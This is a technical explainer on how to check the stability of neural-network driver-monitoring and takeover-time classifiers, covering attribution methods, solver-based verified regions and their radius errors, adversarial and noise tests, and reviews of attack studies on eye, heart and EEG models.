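LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the scores.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, such as one where every feature has its average value, and moves in a straight line to the driver's actual input. A feature's score is the change in its value from the baseline to the actual input, multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the line.

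The linear classifier shows how these scores differ from sensitivity. Driver A is the earlier driver, with g = 1 and v = 0.4. Driver B hardly looked away but is travelling fast, with g = 0.1 and v = 1.6. Both drivers score 0.04. The values in the table are for features that vary independently and a baseline of the average driver, and they leave out the slight shrinking of weights that LIME usually applies.

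| | Driver A: looking away | Driver A: speed | Driver B: looking away | Driver B: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP or integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Smallest change that alters the prediction | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.05 | 0.067 |

For driver B, speed contributes 12 times as much as looking away, but a smaller error in looking away is enough to change the prediction. SHAP and integrated gradients measure how much each input contributes to the difference between this driver's score and the average driver's, which depends on how unusual each reading is. Sensitivity depends only on how the score changes near the current reading. LIME also measures changes near the current reading, so it ranks the inputs in the same order as sensitivity in this example.

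Attribution methods usually explain the score of one of the five categories, but the prediction changes when another category's score exceeds it. A feature that raises both scores equally may therefore get a high attribution and still be unable to change the prediction.

### Can attribution find the sensitive features?

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input if the model could be any of a wide range of functions, as is the case for neural networks of moderate size. An attribution score of zero doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a positive score doesn't show that raising the feature would raise the output. An engineer therefore couldn't use the sign of a steering score in place of an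 asymmetric test.

The theorem covers the worst case, so attribution scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small ReLU networks trained on five standard tabular datasets, such as credit applications and measurements of shellfish. They moved one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution score revealed an unusually large effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better, but not reliably. These networks resemble the takeover-time network more than most image models do, but the test measured changes in the output, and such changes don't necessarily alter the predicted category.

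Later work by Létoffé and colleagues makes the case against SHAP more concrete with an example that has two yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both are 1, the first is therefore the only feature that can change the output by itself.

The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is fixed, 1 when only the first is fixed, 1.25 when only the second is, and 1 when both are. The SHAP scores follow from these averages:

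First feature: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

Second feature: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

SHAP thus assigns a score of zero to the only feature that matters for this input. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the averages, which include parts of the input space that are irrelevant to the prediction. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that a feature with no influence on a prediction can even have the largest absolute score.

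The numbers in these examples were chosen to make SHAP fail, so the examples show that such failures can happen, but not how often they happen in takeover models. Together with the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, though, they are enough reason not to rely on SHAP scores alone when choosing which sensors to protect.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it on many altered inputs. For a small ReLU network, a program can also calculate exactly where changing a single feature changes the predicted category. When only that feature varies, the network's scores form straight segments, so the program can check each segment in turn.

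### Retraining without the low-scoring features

The Safe-SCAD researchers also retrained the network without the features that had scored low. If a retrained network keeps its accuracy, the remaining features contain enough information to classify the test data, but the original network may still have used the removed ones. For example, a retrained network could work out the distance to one lane edge from the distance to the other.

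This kind of test can also underestimate how much the removed features matter. If the retraining data contained the same duplicated records as the original experiment, the smaller network could have recognised the copies from the remaining features and lost little accuracy.

A solver can check a feature's role in the original network without retraining. *Marabou 2.0* describes using the Marabou solver to find sets of features that provably determine a network's output. If such a set for one driver leaves out the heart features, no heart reading within the tested range could change that driver's prediction. The proof applies only to that driver's input, so the omitted features may still be decisive for another driver.

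Removing a feature eliminates its sensor errors but can make the classifier more sensitive to errors in another feature. Suppose a classifier gives the diameters of the left and right pupils a weight of 0.4 each, and a driver's score is 0.04 from the boundary. An error in one diameter must reach 0.1 units to change the prediction. If the designers drop one diameter as redundant and the retrained classifier gives the other a weight of 0.8, an error of 0.05 units is enough, even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

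## Proving that predictions are stable across larger regions

A solver's proof about one driver's input covers only the small box around that input. In the 2021 experiment, the average box allowed each feature to move by 0.0265 scaled units. The proof would cover a second driver only if that driver's readings were this close to the first driver's on all 25 features.

If a feature follows a bell curve, two unrelated drivers come that close on it about 1.5% of the time. If all 25 features were independent, the chance of a match on all of them would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. Real features are correlated, which makes a match more likely, but 2,500 boxes of this size would still contain almost no new drivers.

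Grese and colleagues also looked for larger regions in which the prediction stays the same. They adapted a method that Gopinath, Katz and colleagues introduced in *DeepSafe* (2017). The method groups nearby recorded inputs that belong to the same category, then uses a solver to check whether the network predicts that category throughout each group's region.

### Label-guided k-means

The grouping builds on k-means, a standard method for dividing data into k clusters. K-means starts with k random centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until no point changes cluster. K-means does not use the points' categories, so a cluster can contain both fast and slow drivers.

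Label-guided k-means keeps dividing until that no longer happens. A point's label is its recorded category, as opposed to the one the network predicts.

1. Run k-means on all the data, with k equal to the number of different labels.
2. Check the labels in each cluster.
3. Keep every cluster in which all points have the same label.
4. Run k-means again on each mixed cluster, with k equal to the number of labels in that cluster.
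5. Repeat from step 2 until no mixed clusters remain.

Suppose seven drivers differ only in how long they looked away from the road. Three fast drivers have scaled values of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and four slow drivers have values of 1.1, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. There are two labels, so k starts at 2. The first round puts the three highest values, all from slow drivers, in one cluster and the other four values in a second, mixed cluster. The next round separates the slow driver at 1.1 from the three fast drivers.

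Gopinath and colleagues turn each cluster into a region by setting its radius to the average distance of its points from the centre. They use the average instead of the largest distance because data are sparse near a cluster's edge and other labels may occur there. The cluster of three fast drivers has its centre at 0.2 and a radius of 0.133, so its region leaves out the drivers at 0 and 0.4. This choice is cautious, but it can leave much of a cluster's data outside its region.

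The method assumes that every input inside such a region, recorded or not, has the same true label. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) limits this assumption to dense clusters, where the network has many similar examples to learn from. A solver can't test the assumption because it analyses only the network.

### Testing the centre of each cluster

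DeepSafe fixes the region's size before the solver runs. The solver then looks for an input within the radius for which another category scores at least as high as the cluster's label. It runs one query for each other category, starting with the one that scores highest at the centre, because that query is the most likely to find a counterexample. Finding a counterexample also usually takes less time than completing a proof. If all the queries return UNSAT, the whole tested region is verified.

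Gopinath and colleagues first tried this on a network with five inputs that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. They clustered about 2.7 million labelled inputs and tested the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours each. The solver proved 18 regions completely stable and found counterexamples in six.

Some of those counterexamples were unrealistic combinations of speeds and angles. The researchers repeated the search on the six regions with three inputs fixed at values typical of the cluster, and two regions then had no counterexample. The system's developers accepted the remaining counterexamples as genuine errors but considered them minor borderline cases.

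The method did much worse on handwritten digits, where each image has 784 values. All ten clusters tested contained counterexamples for nearly every wrong digit. The takeover-time network has 25 features, so its input size is closer to the drone network's than to the digit classifier's.

Grese and colleagues instead let the solver determine the region's size. They treated each cluster's centre as an input and searched for its minimum perturbation, as they had done for individual drivers. A cluster with a counterexample near its edge can then still provide a smaller verified region, whereas a pass-or-fail test would reject the whole cluster.

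However, a cluster's centre is an average and may not match any possible driver. Suppose a network takes gender as a binary feature, as DeepTake does, with values scaled to −1 and 1. If half the points in a cluster come from women, the centre is at 0. Even a valid proof for a box that extends 0.169 units either way would then cover no real driver.

### What the clustering produced in 2021 and 2022

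In 2021, Grese and colleagues found 6,138 regions with at least ten points. They discarded 484 because the network misclassified their centres, and tested the other 5,654. The original clusters covered about 88% of the data points. The verified radius averaged 0.847, compared with 1.503 for the original clusters, so the verified regions appeared to extend a little over half as far.

In each of the 484 discarded regions, about 8% of the total, at least ten recorded takeovers share a label, but the network predicts a different category at the centre. Under DeepSafe's rules, such a centre would be a counterexample. It would be useful to know how many of these regions had a slow label and a fast prediction, since that mismatch could delay a handover.

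The minimum of ten points is also weaker than it looks if the clustering used the upsampled data, because all ten could be copies of a single record. Even without copies, they could all come from one moment of one drive.

In 2022, the Safe-SCAD researchers changed the clustering, which reduced the number of single-point regions from more than 9,000 to 5,917. With a five-minute time limit, the number of regions without any verified radius fell from 464 to 116. Both changes are improvements, because a single point provides little information about nearby inputs and a region without a verified radius provides no guarantee. The second drop doesn't necessarily mean that the network had become more stable, since the new clusters have different centres.

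Thousands of single-point regions may also indicate a problem with the data. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that sparse parts of the input space may have too little training data, or that noise or redundant features in dense parts may force the algorithm to keep splitting. The second explanation would fit a takeover dataset in which two nearly identical readings can fall on opposite sides of a category limit, such as 2,802 milliseconds.

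### Why the verified radius is too large

The solver proves that the prediction stays the same in a box that extends δ from the centre along each feature. Grese and colleagues report the distance from the centre to a corner of this box, r = 5δ, as the verified radius, and describe the verified region as every input within r of the centre. That region is a ball that extends beyond the box everywhere except at the corners, and the solver has proved nothing about the parts outside the box. The largest ball the proof guarantees has radius δ, because any larger ball would extend past the sides of the box. The average reported radius of 0.847 therefore falls to 0.847/5, or about 0.169, which is roughly 11% of the original clusters' radius instead of 56%. This correction is an independent calculation from the published formula, not a result reported by the Safe-SCAD project.

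The difference can matter, as the two-feature network solved by hand earlier shows. At a centre of g = 1 (looking away) and v = 0.4 (speed), the network predicts "slow" and the minimum perturbation is 0.15. The verified region is a square with sides just under 0.3, and a circle through its corners has a radius of about 0.212.

A curved sliver lies between each side of the square and the circle, and the four slivers make up 36% of the circle's area. An input with g = 0.8 and the same speed is 0.2 from the centre, inside the left-hand sliver. The network predicts "fast" there, although the circle is supposed to contain only "slow" predictions.

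With 25 features, almost the entire ball is outside the box. The table compares the volumes of the three shapes around the same centre.

| Shape | Volume compared with the box | What the solver has proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius δ | about 1/35,000,000,000 | stable throughout |
| Box extending δ along each feature | 1 | stable throughout |
| Ball of radius 5δ | about 8,500,000 | stable only inside the box |

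A different definition of distance wouldn't solve the problem. If one feature moves by nearly 5δ and the others stay fixed, the input is nearly 5δ from the centre whether distance is measured in a straight line, as the sum of the changes or as the largest single change. The input therefore counts as inside the region, even though one feature has moved almost five times as far as the solver checked.

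Some of the unproved part of the ball may still be stable. When the search ends with a counterexample just outside the box, that counterexample is at most slightly more than 5δ from the centre. The largest stable ball then has a radius between δ and about 5δ, so the reported radius is close to the highest possible value.

With a straight decision boundary, the true radius would be 5δ if all 25 features had equal weight and δ if only one feature mattered. The takeover-time network was more sensitive to some features than to others, so the radius is probably less than 5δ in most regions.

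Anyone with the list of regions could look for direct evidence that the reported radii are wrong. If two centres with different labels are closer together than the sum of their reported radii, their balls overlap. The network can't predict both labels for an input in the overlap, so at least one of the radii must be wrong. Two balls of average radius would overlap if their centres were less than about 1.69 units apart.

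DeepSafe avoids this error. Its solver can't represent a ball exactly, so Gopinath and colleagues search a smaller diamond-shaped region inside it and state that a proof covers only that region. The inequality that justifies this step is reversed in their paper, but the diamond does fit inside the ball. For the five-input drone network, the diamond fills only about 5% of the ball's volume.

The online guidance by Grese and Pasareanu shows no sign of a later correction. In July 2026, it still described a safe region as all the inputs within the verified radius of its centre.

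Even after correction, the average box around a cluster centre extends 0.169 units along each feature, more than six times as far as the average box around an individual input. Part of this difference arises because Grese and colleagues tested only centres that the network classified correctly, in groups whose inputs all had the same label.

### Looking up regions while driving

The guidance suggests using the verified regions as run-time guards, or giving them to a safety controller in a searchable form. The car would use a prediction only if the current input was inside a verified region with the same label. If the input was outside every region, the prediction might still be correct, but there would be no proof that it was stable.

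A lookup is much faster than running the solver in the car. Searching 5,654 regions with 25 features each takes at most about 141,000 simple comparisons, which an ordinary processor can finish in well under a second.

The radius error would cause the car to use predictions that the solver never verified. In the two-feature example, an input with g = 0.81 and v = 0.4 is inside the circle, and the network predicts "slow", which matches the region's label. The lookup would treat this prediction as verified, although lowering g by 0.01 changes it to "fast". Around a "fast" region, the same error could lead a controller to rely on an unstable prediction of a quick takeover.

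Comparing the labels catches only some of these cases. For an input in the unproved part of the ball, the lookup rejects the network's prediction if it differs from the region's label. If they match, the lookup accepts the prediction, however close the input is to the decision boundary.

The remedy is to check whether the input is inside the box. With c as the region's centre, the car would require

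|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ δ for every feature i

Inside the box, the prediction must match the region's label, so a mismatch would mean that the software has a fault or that the network differs from the verified one. Dividing every reported radius by five would also make the lookup sound, but it would exclude nearly all of the verified volume.

The corrected lookup is likely to accept far fewer inputs. For example, an input halfway between the centre and the edge of the reported ball would be inside the box only about 30% of the time, if its differences from the centre were spread randomly over the 25 features.

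Software can ensure that a proof applies to the stated region. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs about neural networks with Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. The system calculates upper and lower bounds on each category's score within a box, and checks that these bounds are valid for the stated region. If the region has another shape, the system can use a box that encloses it. Grese and colleagues instead enclosed the box in a ball.

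Being inside the box is still not enough if the sensors are inaccurate. The lookup uses the recorded input, while the driver's true values may be slightly different. If a recorded value is right at the edge of the box, even a tiny error means that the true value is outside. If eᵢ is the largest expected error in feature i, the car should require

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ δ − eᵢ for every feature i

The network would then give the same prediction for the true values as for the recorded ones. In an average region (δ = 0.169), the steering error of 0.05 scaled units from the earlier example would reduce the permitted distance to 0.119. The constant pupil error of 0.2 units is larger than δ, so an average region could not guarantee a stable prediction with that eye tracker. The solver could instead test boxes with a different width for each feature, allowing more room for features that are measured inaccurately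 but hardly affect the prediction.

The software in the car also has to match what the solver analysed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, a mathematical function with exact numbers, from the deployed network. The car's processor rounds its calculations, so a proof about the theoretical network doesn't automatically apply to the deployed one. Making each box slightly smaller would help if engineers also had a reliable limit on the rounding error.

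Globally robust networks also come with a function that certifies each prediction directly, without a list of regions. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) study these networks in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They found that earlier versions of the certifying code could wrongly certify predictions, and that an attacker could exploit this. They then wrote a certifier and formally proved its code correct. A takeover model would have to be designed as a globally robust network from the start, but it could then check predictions for drivers who are far from any recorded cluster.

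Both approaches check only the current input. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor for control systems that also estimates which states the system could reach within a short time. If the safety proof doesn't hold for all of them, the monitor can trigger a fallback before the system leaves the certified region. A takeover monitor could similarly give the controller some warning before the proof stops applying, since many of the network's features summarise the last ten seconds and change gradually.

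### Recorded points and future drivers

The 88% figure is the share of recorded data points in the original clusters, and the share inside the verified boxes is probably much lower. If the 1.503 radius is the average distance of the points from their centre, as in DeepSafe, a typical point differs from the centre by at least 0.3 units on some feature. An average box extends only 0.169.

Neither share would measure how often the lookup could accept a new driver's prediction. The recordings come from only 17 people, and a cluster can cover thousands of samples from one of them without covering anyone else. A new driver may have larger pupils or hold the wheel differently, and a difference on one feature is enough to put the input outside a box. If the 25 features were independent and normally distributed, the chance that two drivers would be within 0.169 units on all of them would be below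 1 in 10²⁵.

A better test would leave out one participant, retrain the network and rebuild the regions using the other 16, then count how many of the excluded driver's inputs are inside a verified box. Repeating this for each of the 17 participants would show how much coverage varies between people. The test should leave duplicates out of the count and give separate results for slow drivers.

The same test would show how often a verified region's label is wrong for a new driver. Gopinath and colleagues warn that if the training data are not representative, the cluster and the network can have the same label even though it is wrong for part of the region. The recorded drivers were probably all between 18 and 30 years old. An older driver could produce the same sensor readings as a fast 25-year-old and still need longer to take over, but the lookup would accept the "fast" prediction.

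## Testing with attacks and random changes

A solver may take too long to prove that a large network's prediction is stable. Engineers can instead run the classifier on altered copies of an input and check whether the prediction changes. An attack searches for a harmful change, while a noise test makes changes at random. Researchers have used these methods on models of drowsiness, eye closure, distraction and gaze, but no published study appears to have attacked a takeover classifier directly.

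### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, changes every input value in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's score for the correct category y falls relative to the others. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope of the loss for each input value. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves each value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. The limit ε means the same as the box size δ in the solver's queries. To aim for a particular wrong category, the attacker replaces y with that category in the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

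The two-feature network solved by hand earlier predicts "slow" for the driver with g = 1 (looking away) and v = 0.4 (speed). At that input, lowering either feature weakens the prediction, so FGSM lowers both by ε. With ε = 0.16, this gives g = 0.84 and v = 0.24, and the network still predicts "slow". The prediction changes only at ε = 0.2, although the true minimum perturbation is 0.15. FGSM misses the smaller change because one of the network's two units is off at the starting point and does not affect the slope there.

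Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slope after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. *Robust SleepNets* (Alparslan and Kim, 2021) describes a version that starts from a random point within the limit. In the hand-solved network with ε = 0.16, PGD fails when started from the driver's own input, but succeeds from the roughly 24% of random starting points where the second unit is already on. Ten random starts have about a 93% chance of finding a counterexample. Drawing 1,000 random points from the box gives about the same chance.

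DeepFool looks for the smallest change that would move an input into another category. It treats the decision boundary as flat near the current input, steps towards it, and repeats this until the prediction changes.

All three methods need the model's internal details to calculate slopes. An attacker without these details can build a substitute model, attack it, and then try the same changes on the real one. The methods also don't work directly on decision trees, such as the XGBoost models that Liang and colleagues used for takeovers. A tree's output changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

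### What a successful or failed attack proves

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum perturbation, because it shows that a change of that size can alter the prediction, while a proof gives a lower bound. The table shows how the two bounds combine for the hand-solved network, whose true minimum is 0.15.

| Test | Result | What follows for the minimum perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Solver, δ = 0.140625 | proof that the prediction is stable | it is above 0.140625 |
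| PGD with random starts, ε = 0.16 | prediction changes | it is at most 0.16 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | prediction changes | it is at most 0.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.16 | prediction stays the same | nothing |

A failed attack does not prove that a prediction is stable, because the search may have missed a change that would alter it. Accuracy under attack can therefore overstate how well a classifier withstands small changes, and a better attack could lower it. The attack success rate, the share of tested inputs whose prediction an attack changes within a stated limit, can understate but not overstate how many of those inputs are vulnerable.

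According to the solver's results, a perfect attack limited to 0.1 scaled units would change the takeover-time network's prediction for at least 73% of the tested inputs. A weak attack might succeed on far fewer inputs and make the network look safer.

Attacks can also reduce the number of solver queries. If PGD changes a prediction with ε = 0.03, the binary search can start with the range 0 to 0.03 instead of 0 to 1, which eliminates about five of the 17 queries.

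### Flip rates under random noise

The flip rate is the share of randomly altered copies of an input that get a different prediction from the original:

flip rate = number of changed predictions / number of random trials

Suppose an engineer adds random noise to one driver's input 1,000 times and the prediction never changes. The true probability of a change, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no changes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.3%. If the prediction had changed in 12 of the 1,000 trials, the estimate of p would be 1.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 2.1%.

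An upper limit of 0.3% may not be low enough. A car that made a new prediction every second could have up to 11 flips an hour at that rate. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a flip. Running that many trials is feasible for a network as small as the takeover-time network if a computer generates the noise, but not if a person has to sit in front of a real sensor for each one.

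The limit applies only to the kind of noise used in the test. In the earlier example with 25 equally weighted features, independent noise flips the prediction about once in 3.5 million trials, so 1,000 trials would almost certainly produce no flips. If a single cause shifted all the features together, about 160 of the 1,000 trials would produce a flip.

It also applies only to the people in the test. If a fault affects none of five test drivers, up to 45% of all drivers could still be affected, at the same 95% confidence level. Thousands of recordings from each of the five would not lower that figure by much.

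Random noise is usually a poor substitute for an attack, especially when the input has many values. Independent errors mostly cancel, so an attack on a linear classifier with n equally weighted inputs moves the score √n times as far as noise of the same typical size. That is 5 times as far for 25 features and 166 times as far for the 27,648 values in a 96-by-96-pixel colour photograph.

### Randomized smoothing

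Randomized smoothing turns random trials into a guarantee, but for a modified classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each copy, and predicts the category that comes up most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ on every feature, no change with a straight-line length below R can alter the smoothed prediction, where

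R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower limit on the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the winning category, and it must be above 50%. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The formula comes from the case of a straight boundary. If a driver is 0.04 units from the boundary and the noise has σ = 0.04, a noisy copy crosses only when its noise in that direction exceeds one standard deviation, so about 84% of the copies keep the category. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so R is 0.04, the exact distance to the boundary. For the same p, a boundary of another shape can be further away but never closer, so R is a safe lower bound on the distance.

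The test with no flips in 1,000 trials gives p of at least 99.7%, so R is 2.75σ, or 0.275 units with σ = 0.1. Spread equally over 25 features, this allows a change of 0.055 in each, about twice the takeover-time network's mean minimum perturbation. However, the 0.055 figure applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network could still have a counterexample much closer to the driver's input, because smoothing outvotes counterexamples without removing them. There is also up to a 5% chance that the lower limit on p is too high.

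More noise can increase R, but it also hides real differences between drivers. If the noisy copies of an input split evenly across a boundary, the smoothed classifier's prediction for that input has no guarantee. Adding normally distributed noise to categorical features, such as gender or the driver's side task, also produces values that don't exist.

Running the takeover-time network 1,000 times takes only about 1.2 million multiplications. Smoothing a camera network takes much more computation. In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) timed six compact networks on a small embedded computer, where they took 13 to 64 milliseconds per pair of eye images. Processing 1,000 copies of a pair one after another would take 13 to 64 seconds.

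### Noise, blur and brightness in eye images

Those six networks classify an eye as open or closed, which a drowsiness monitor uses to assess the driver. Florez-Zela trained them on near-infrared photographs of 26 people and tested them on 9,377 images of five others. The test images had added noise, motion blur and changes in brightness, each at three levels. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 brightness steps out of 255 at the mild level and 25 at the moderate level.

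| Network | Closed eyes called open: no noise | Mild | Moderate | Open eyes called closed: no noise | Mild | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 1% | 0% | 18% | 4% | 100% | 77% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1% | 81% | 84% | 9% | 19% | 17% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 1% | 1% | 3% | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 77% | 99% |
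| EfficientFormer-L1 | 1% | 40% | 100% | 2% | 35% | 0% |

Without noise, all six networks classified between 98% and 99% of images correctly. With mild noise, two of them classified every eye as closed, which in a car would cause constant false alarms. EfficientNet-B0 made a more dangerous error, classifying 81% of closed eyes as open.

Overall accuracy would largely hide the first fault. Closed eyes appear in 86% of the test images, so a network that classifies every eye as closed is 86% accurate. Its overall flip rate is only about 14%, even though the prediction changes for every image previously classified as open. A takeover test should therefore report slow-to-fast and fast-to-slow flips separately.

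Errors can fall as noise increases. EfficientFormer-L1 misclassified 35% of open eyes as closed under mild noise, none under moderate noise and 74% under severe noise. A network that passes a test at one noise level may therefore still fail at a milder one. By contrast, a solver's proof for a given perturbation size also covers all smaller perturbations.

Blur mostly caused false alarms. Even under severe blur, the networks classified fewer than 1% of closed eyes as open, but they classified 18% to 36% of open eyes as closed. Changes in brightness usually did less harm. One likely reason is that Florez-Zela varied the brightness of the training images but did not add noise to them.

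DeiT-Tiny was the most robust, but with severe noise it still classified 11% of closed eyes as open. At 30 images a second, if the errors were independent, it would classify every image of a one-second closure correctly only about 3% of the time. A drowsiness monitor that restarted its count at every "open" image would miss nearly all such closures, so it would need to tolerate short interruptions, as EU rules require distraction warnings to do.

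Florez-Zela also tested the networks on images from RT-BENE, a collection of blinks filmed in more natural conditions. Without any added noise, ShuffleNetV2 mistook 81% of the frames with open eyes for blinks. Training a new copy on RT-BENE images cut this error rate by 70 percentage points on the people used for the comparison, but raised the share of missed blinks by 11 points.

Training data can also change the way a model fails. RepViT-M1.0 classified almost all eyes as closed when moderate noise affected the near-infrared images. After training on RT-BENE, it detected no blinks in one of the moderate-noise tests. A design that errs on the side of caution with one dataset may not do so with another.

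In the final comparison, a network had to classify at least half of each category correctly under all 21 altered conditions, and none of the six networks did. DeiT-Tiny came closest, with 31% in its worst condition. A second requirement rejected any network that gave 95% or more of the frames the same label. About 96% of these frames show open eyes, so even a perfect network would have failed. This flaw did not affect the outcome, because every network had already failed the first requirement.

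### Gradient attacks on camera models

In *Driver Distraction Detection in Extreme Conditions Using Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Hollósi, Kovács and colleagues (2025) used FGSM to attack models that classify a bus driver as calling, texting, talking, drowsy or normal. Their 11,665 images show nine drivers on real routes in Hungary. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

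The researchers compared 38 networks, some of which had Kolmogorov–Arnold layers. A standard layer multiplies each input by a fixed weight, while a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer passes each input through a curve learned in training. The table gives the accuracy of four designs at the end of training.

| Network | Standard layers: unaltered images | Standard layers: FGSM | With Kolmogorov–Arnold layer: unaltered images | With Kolmogorov–Arnold layer: FGSM |
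|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 91% | 19% | 95% | 46% |
| ResNet18 | 93% | 23% | 93% | 58% |
| DenseNet201 | 95% | 23% | 97% | 38% |
| VGG13 | 93% | 54% | 93% | 39% |

Always answering "talking", the most common category, would have been right for 33% of the test images. Three of the four standard networks did worse than that under attack, even though the attack changed each pixel value by only about 3% of the brightness range.

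The new layers improved accuracy under attack in 13 of 20 comparisons, but in only one of the five with VGG networks. Hollósi and colleagues trained each version once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The small convolutional network with the new layer reached 71% accuracy under attack during training but ended at 46%, a drop larger than many of the differences between designs. The researchers also say the results under attack came from a second round of training, so it is unclear whether those networks had trained on attacked images.

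Images were assigned at random to training and testing, so the same nine drivers appear in both. The accuracy on unaltered images is therefore probably higher than it would be for drivers who were not in the training data.

Hollósi and colleagues use FGSM to represent bad weather and poor visibility. They describe its noise as much more extreme than lens dirt or glare, but glare can change a pixel by far more than 8 steps. FGSM is so damaging because it shifts every value in the worst direction, which weather does not do. Their figures are useful for comparing networks under one attack, but are little help in predicting how the networks would perform in fog.

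Alparslan and Kim's 2021 study shows how a weak attack can mislead. They trained networks to recognise closed eyes, some from images of the eyes and others from whole faces, and tested them on 962 eye images and 485 face images. They also trained some versions on rotated, shifted and zoomed copies. The table shows the networks' accuracy before and after each attack.

| Model | Unaltered images | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
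|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 95% | 82% | 52% | 56% |
| Eyes, with altered training copies | 93% | 87% | 51% | 69% |
| Faces | 90% | 79% | 49% | 62% |
| Faces, with altered training copies | 73% | 84% | 51% | 60% |

PGD appears to be the weakest attack, although with the same limit and sensible settings it should usually do at least as much damage as FGSM. In the last row, the attacked images were easier to classify than the originals. Poor settings or a fault in the experiment is a more likely explanation than Alparslan and Kim's suggestion that PGD can't alter something as localised as a closed eye, because FGSM easily altered the same predictions.

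The DeepFool results are also odd, because DeepFool normally continues until the prediction changes and so should leave few images correctly classified. Because it stops just past the decision boundary, rounding the pixel values could undo the change. The study gives no perturbation limit for any of the attacks, so its figures can't be compared with the 8 steps that Hollósi and colleagues allowed, or used to bound the minimum perturbation.

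*BB-Patch* (2024) describes an attack that strongly changes a small area of the image instead of slightly changing the whole image. The attack requires access only to the model's outputs. The study applies the patch to side-view photographs of 44 drivers, which a model classifies as safe or unsafe driving. The relevant measures for a patch are how much of the image it covers and where it is, rather than a limit on how much each pixel changes.

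### Heart and brain signals

Heart-rate variability is closer to the takeover-time network's inputs than photographs are. *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Vitorino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 14 people at increasing levels of sleep deprivation. The researchers calculated heart features over windows of 60 to 210 seconds, much longer than DeepTake's 10-second windows. On unaltered data, the best model had an F1 score of 82%.

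The attack was designed to change "drowsy" predictions to "awake", the more dangerous direction. It used only the predicted categories, so it also worked on decision trees. It kept the features within ranges and combinations that occurred in the recordings. It stopped after 30 rounds, or earlier if it had changed every "drowsy" prediction. Of the six models attacked, only an XGBoost model with 90-second windows kept an F1 score above 60%. A model that always predicted "awake" would score below 50%.

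Vitorino and colleagues do not state how far the attack moved the features. After many rounds, a drowsy person's features might look like those of someone who is awake, which would make "awake" a reasonable prediction. The results therefore show that realistic-looking values can mislead the models, but not that small sensor errors would.

The scores before the attack are probably too high. Each window shares half its heartbeats with the next, and the researchers randomly assigned 70% of the windows to training. A typical test window therefore has about a 91% chance of sharing heartbeats with at least one training window.

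Electroencephalograms (EEGs) record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) attacked models that estimate drowsiness and reaction time from EEGs. The drowsiness data came from 15 people in a driving experiment, and the reaction-time data came from 17 people who responded to a signal on a screen. Reaction time is the closest measure to takeover time in any of these attack studies.

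The models output a number instead of a category, and an attack counted as successful if it raised that number by at least 0.2. Two attacks, one similar to PGD, succeeded about 99% of the time or more. The researchers also added random noise with about the same Euclidean norm as the larger attack, and it never succeeded. This comparison is more informative than most because it used the same data and models, and changes of similar size.

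For one of the drowsiness models, the smaller attack moved the inputs less than a third as far as the random noise did, and still succeeded 99.9% of the time. Changes designed for a neural network also often misled a simpler linear model, and vice versa, so an attacker might not need the details of the model in the car.

A rise of 0.2 is about the size of the drowsiness models' typical error on people who weren't in their training data. The attack's errors were therefore ordinary in size, but an attacker could choose their direction. Meng and colleagues tested only increases, which would make a driver seem drowsier or slower. A decrease would be more dangerous, and they note that the same method can produce one.

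### Gaze estimates and time windows

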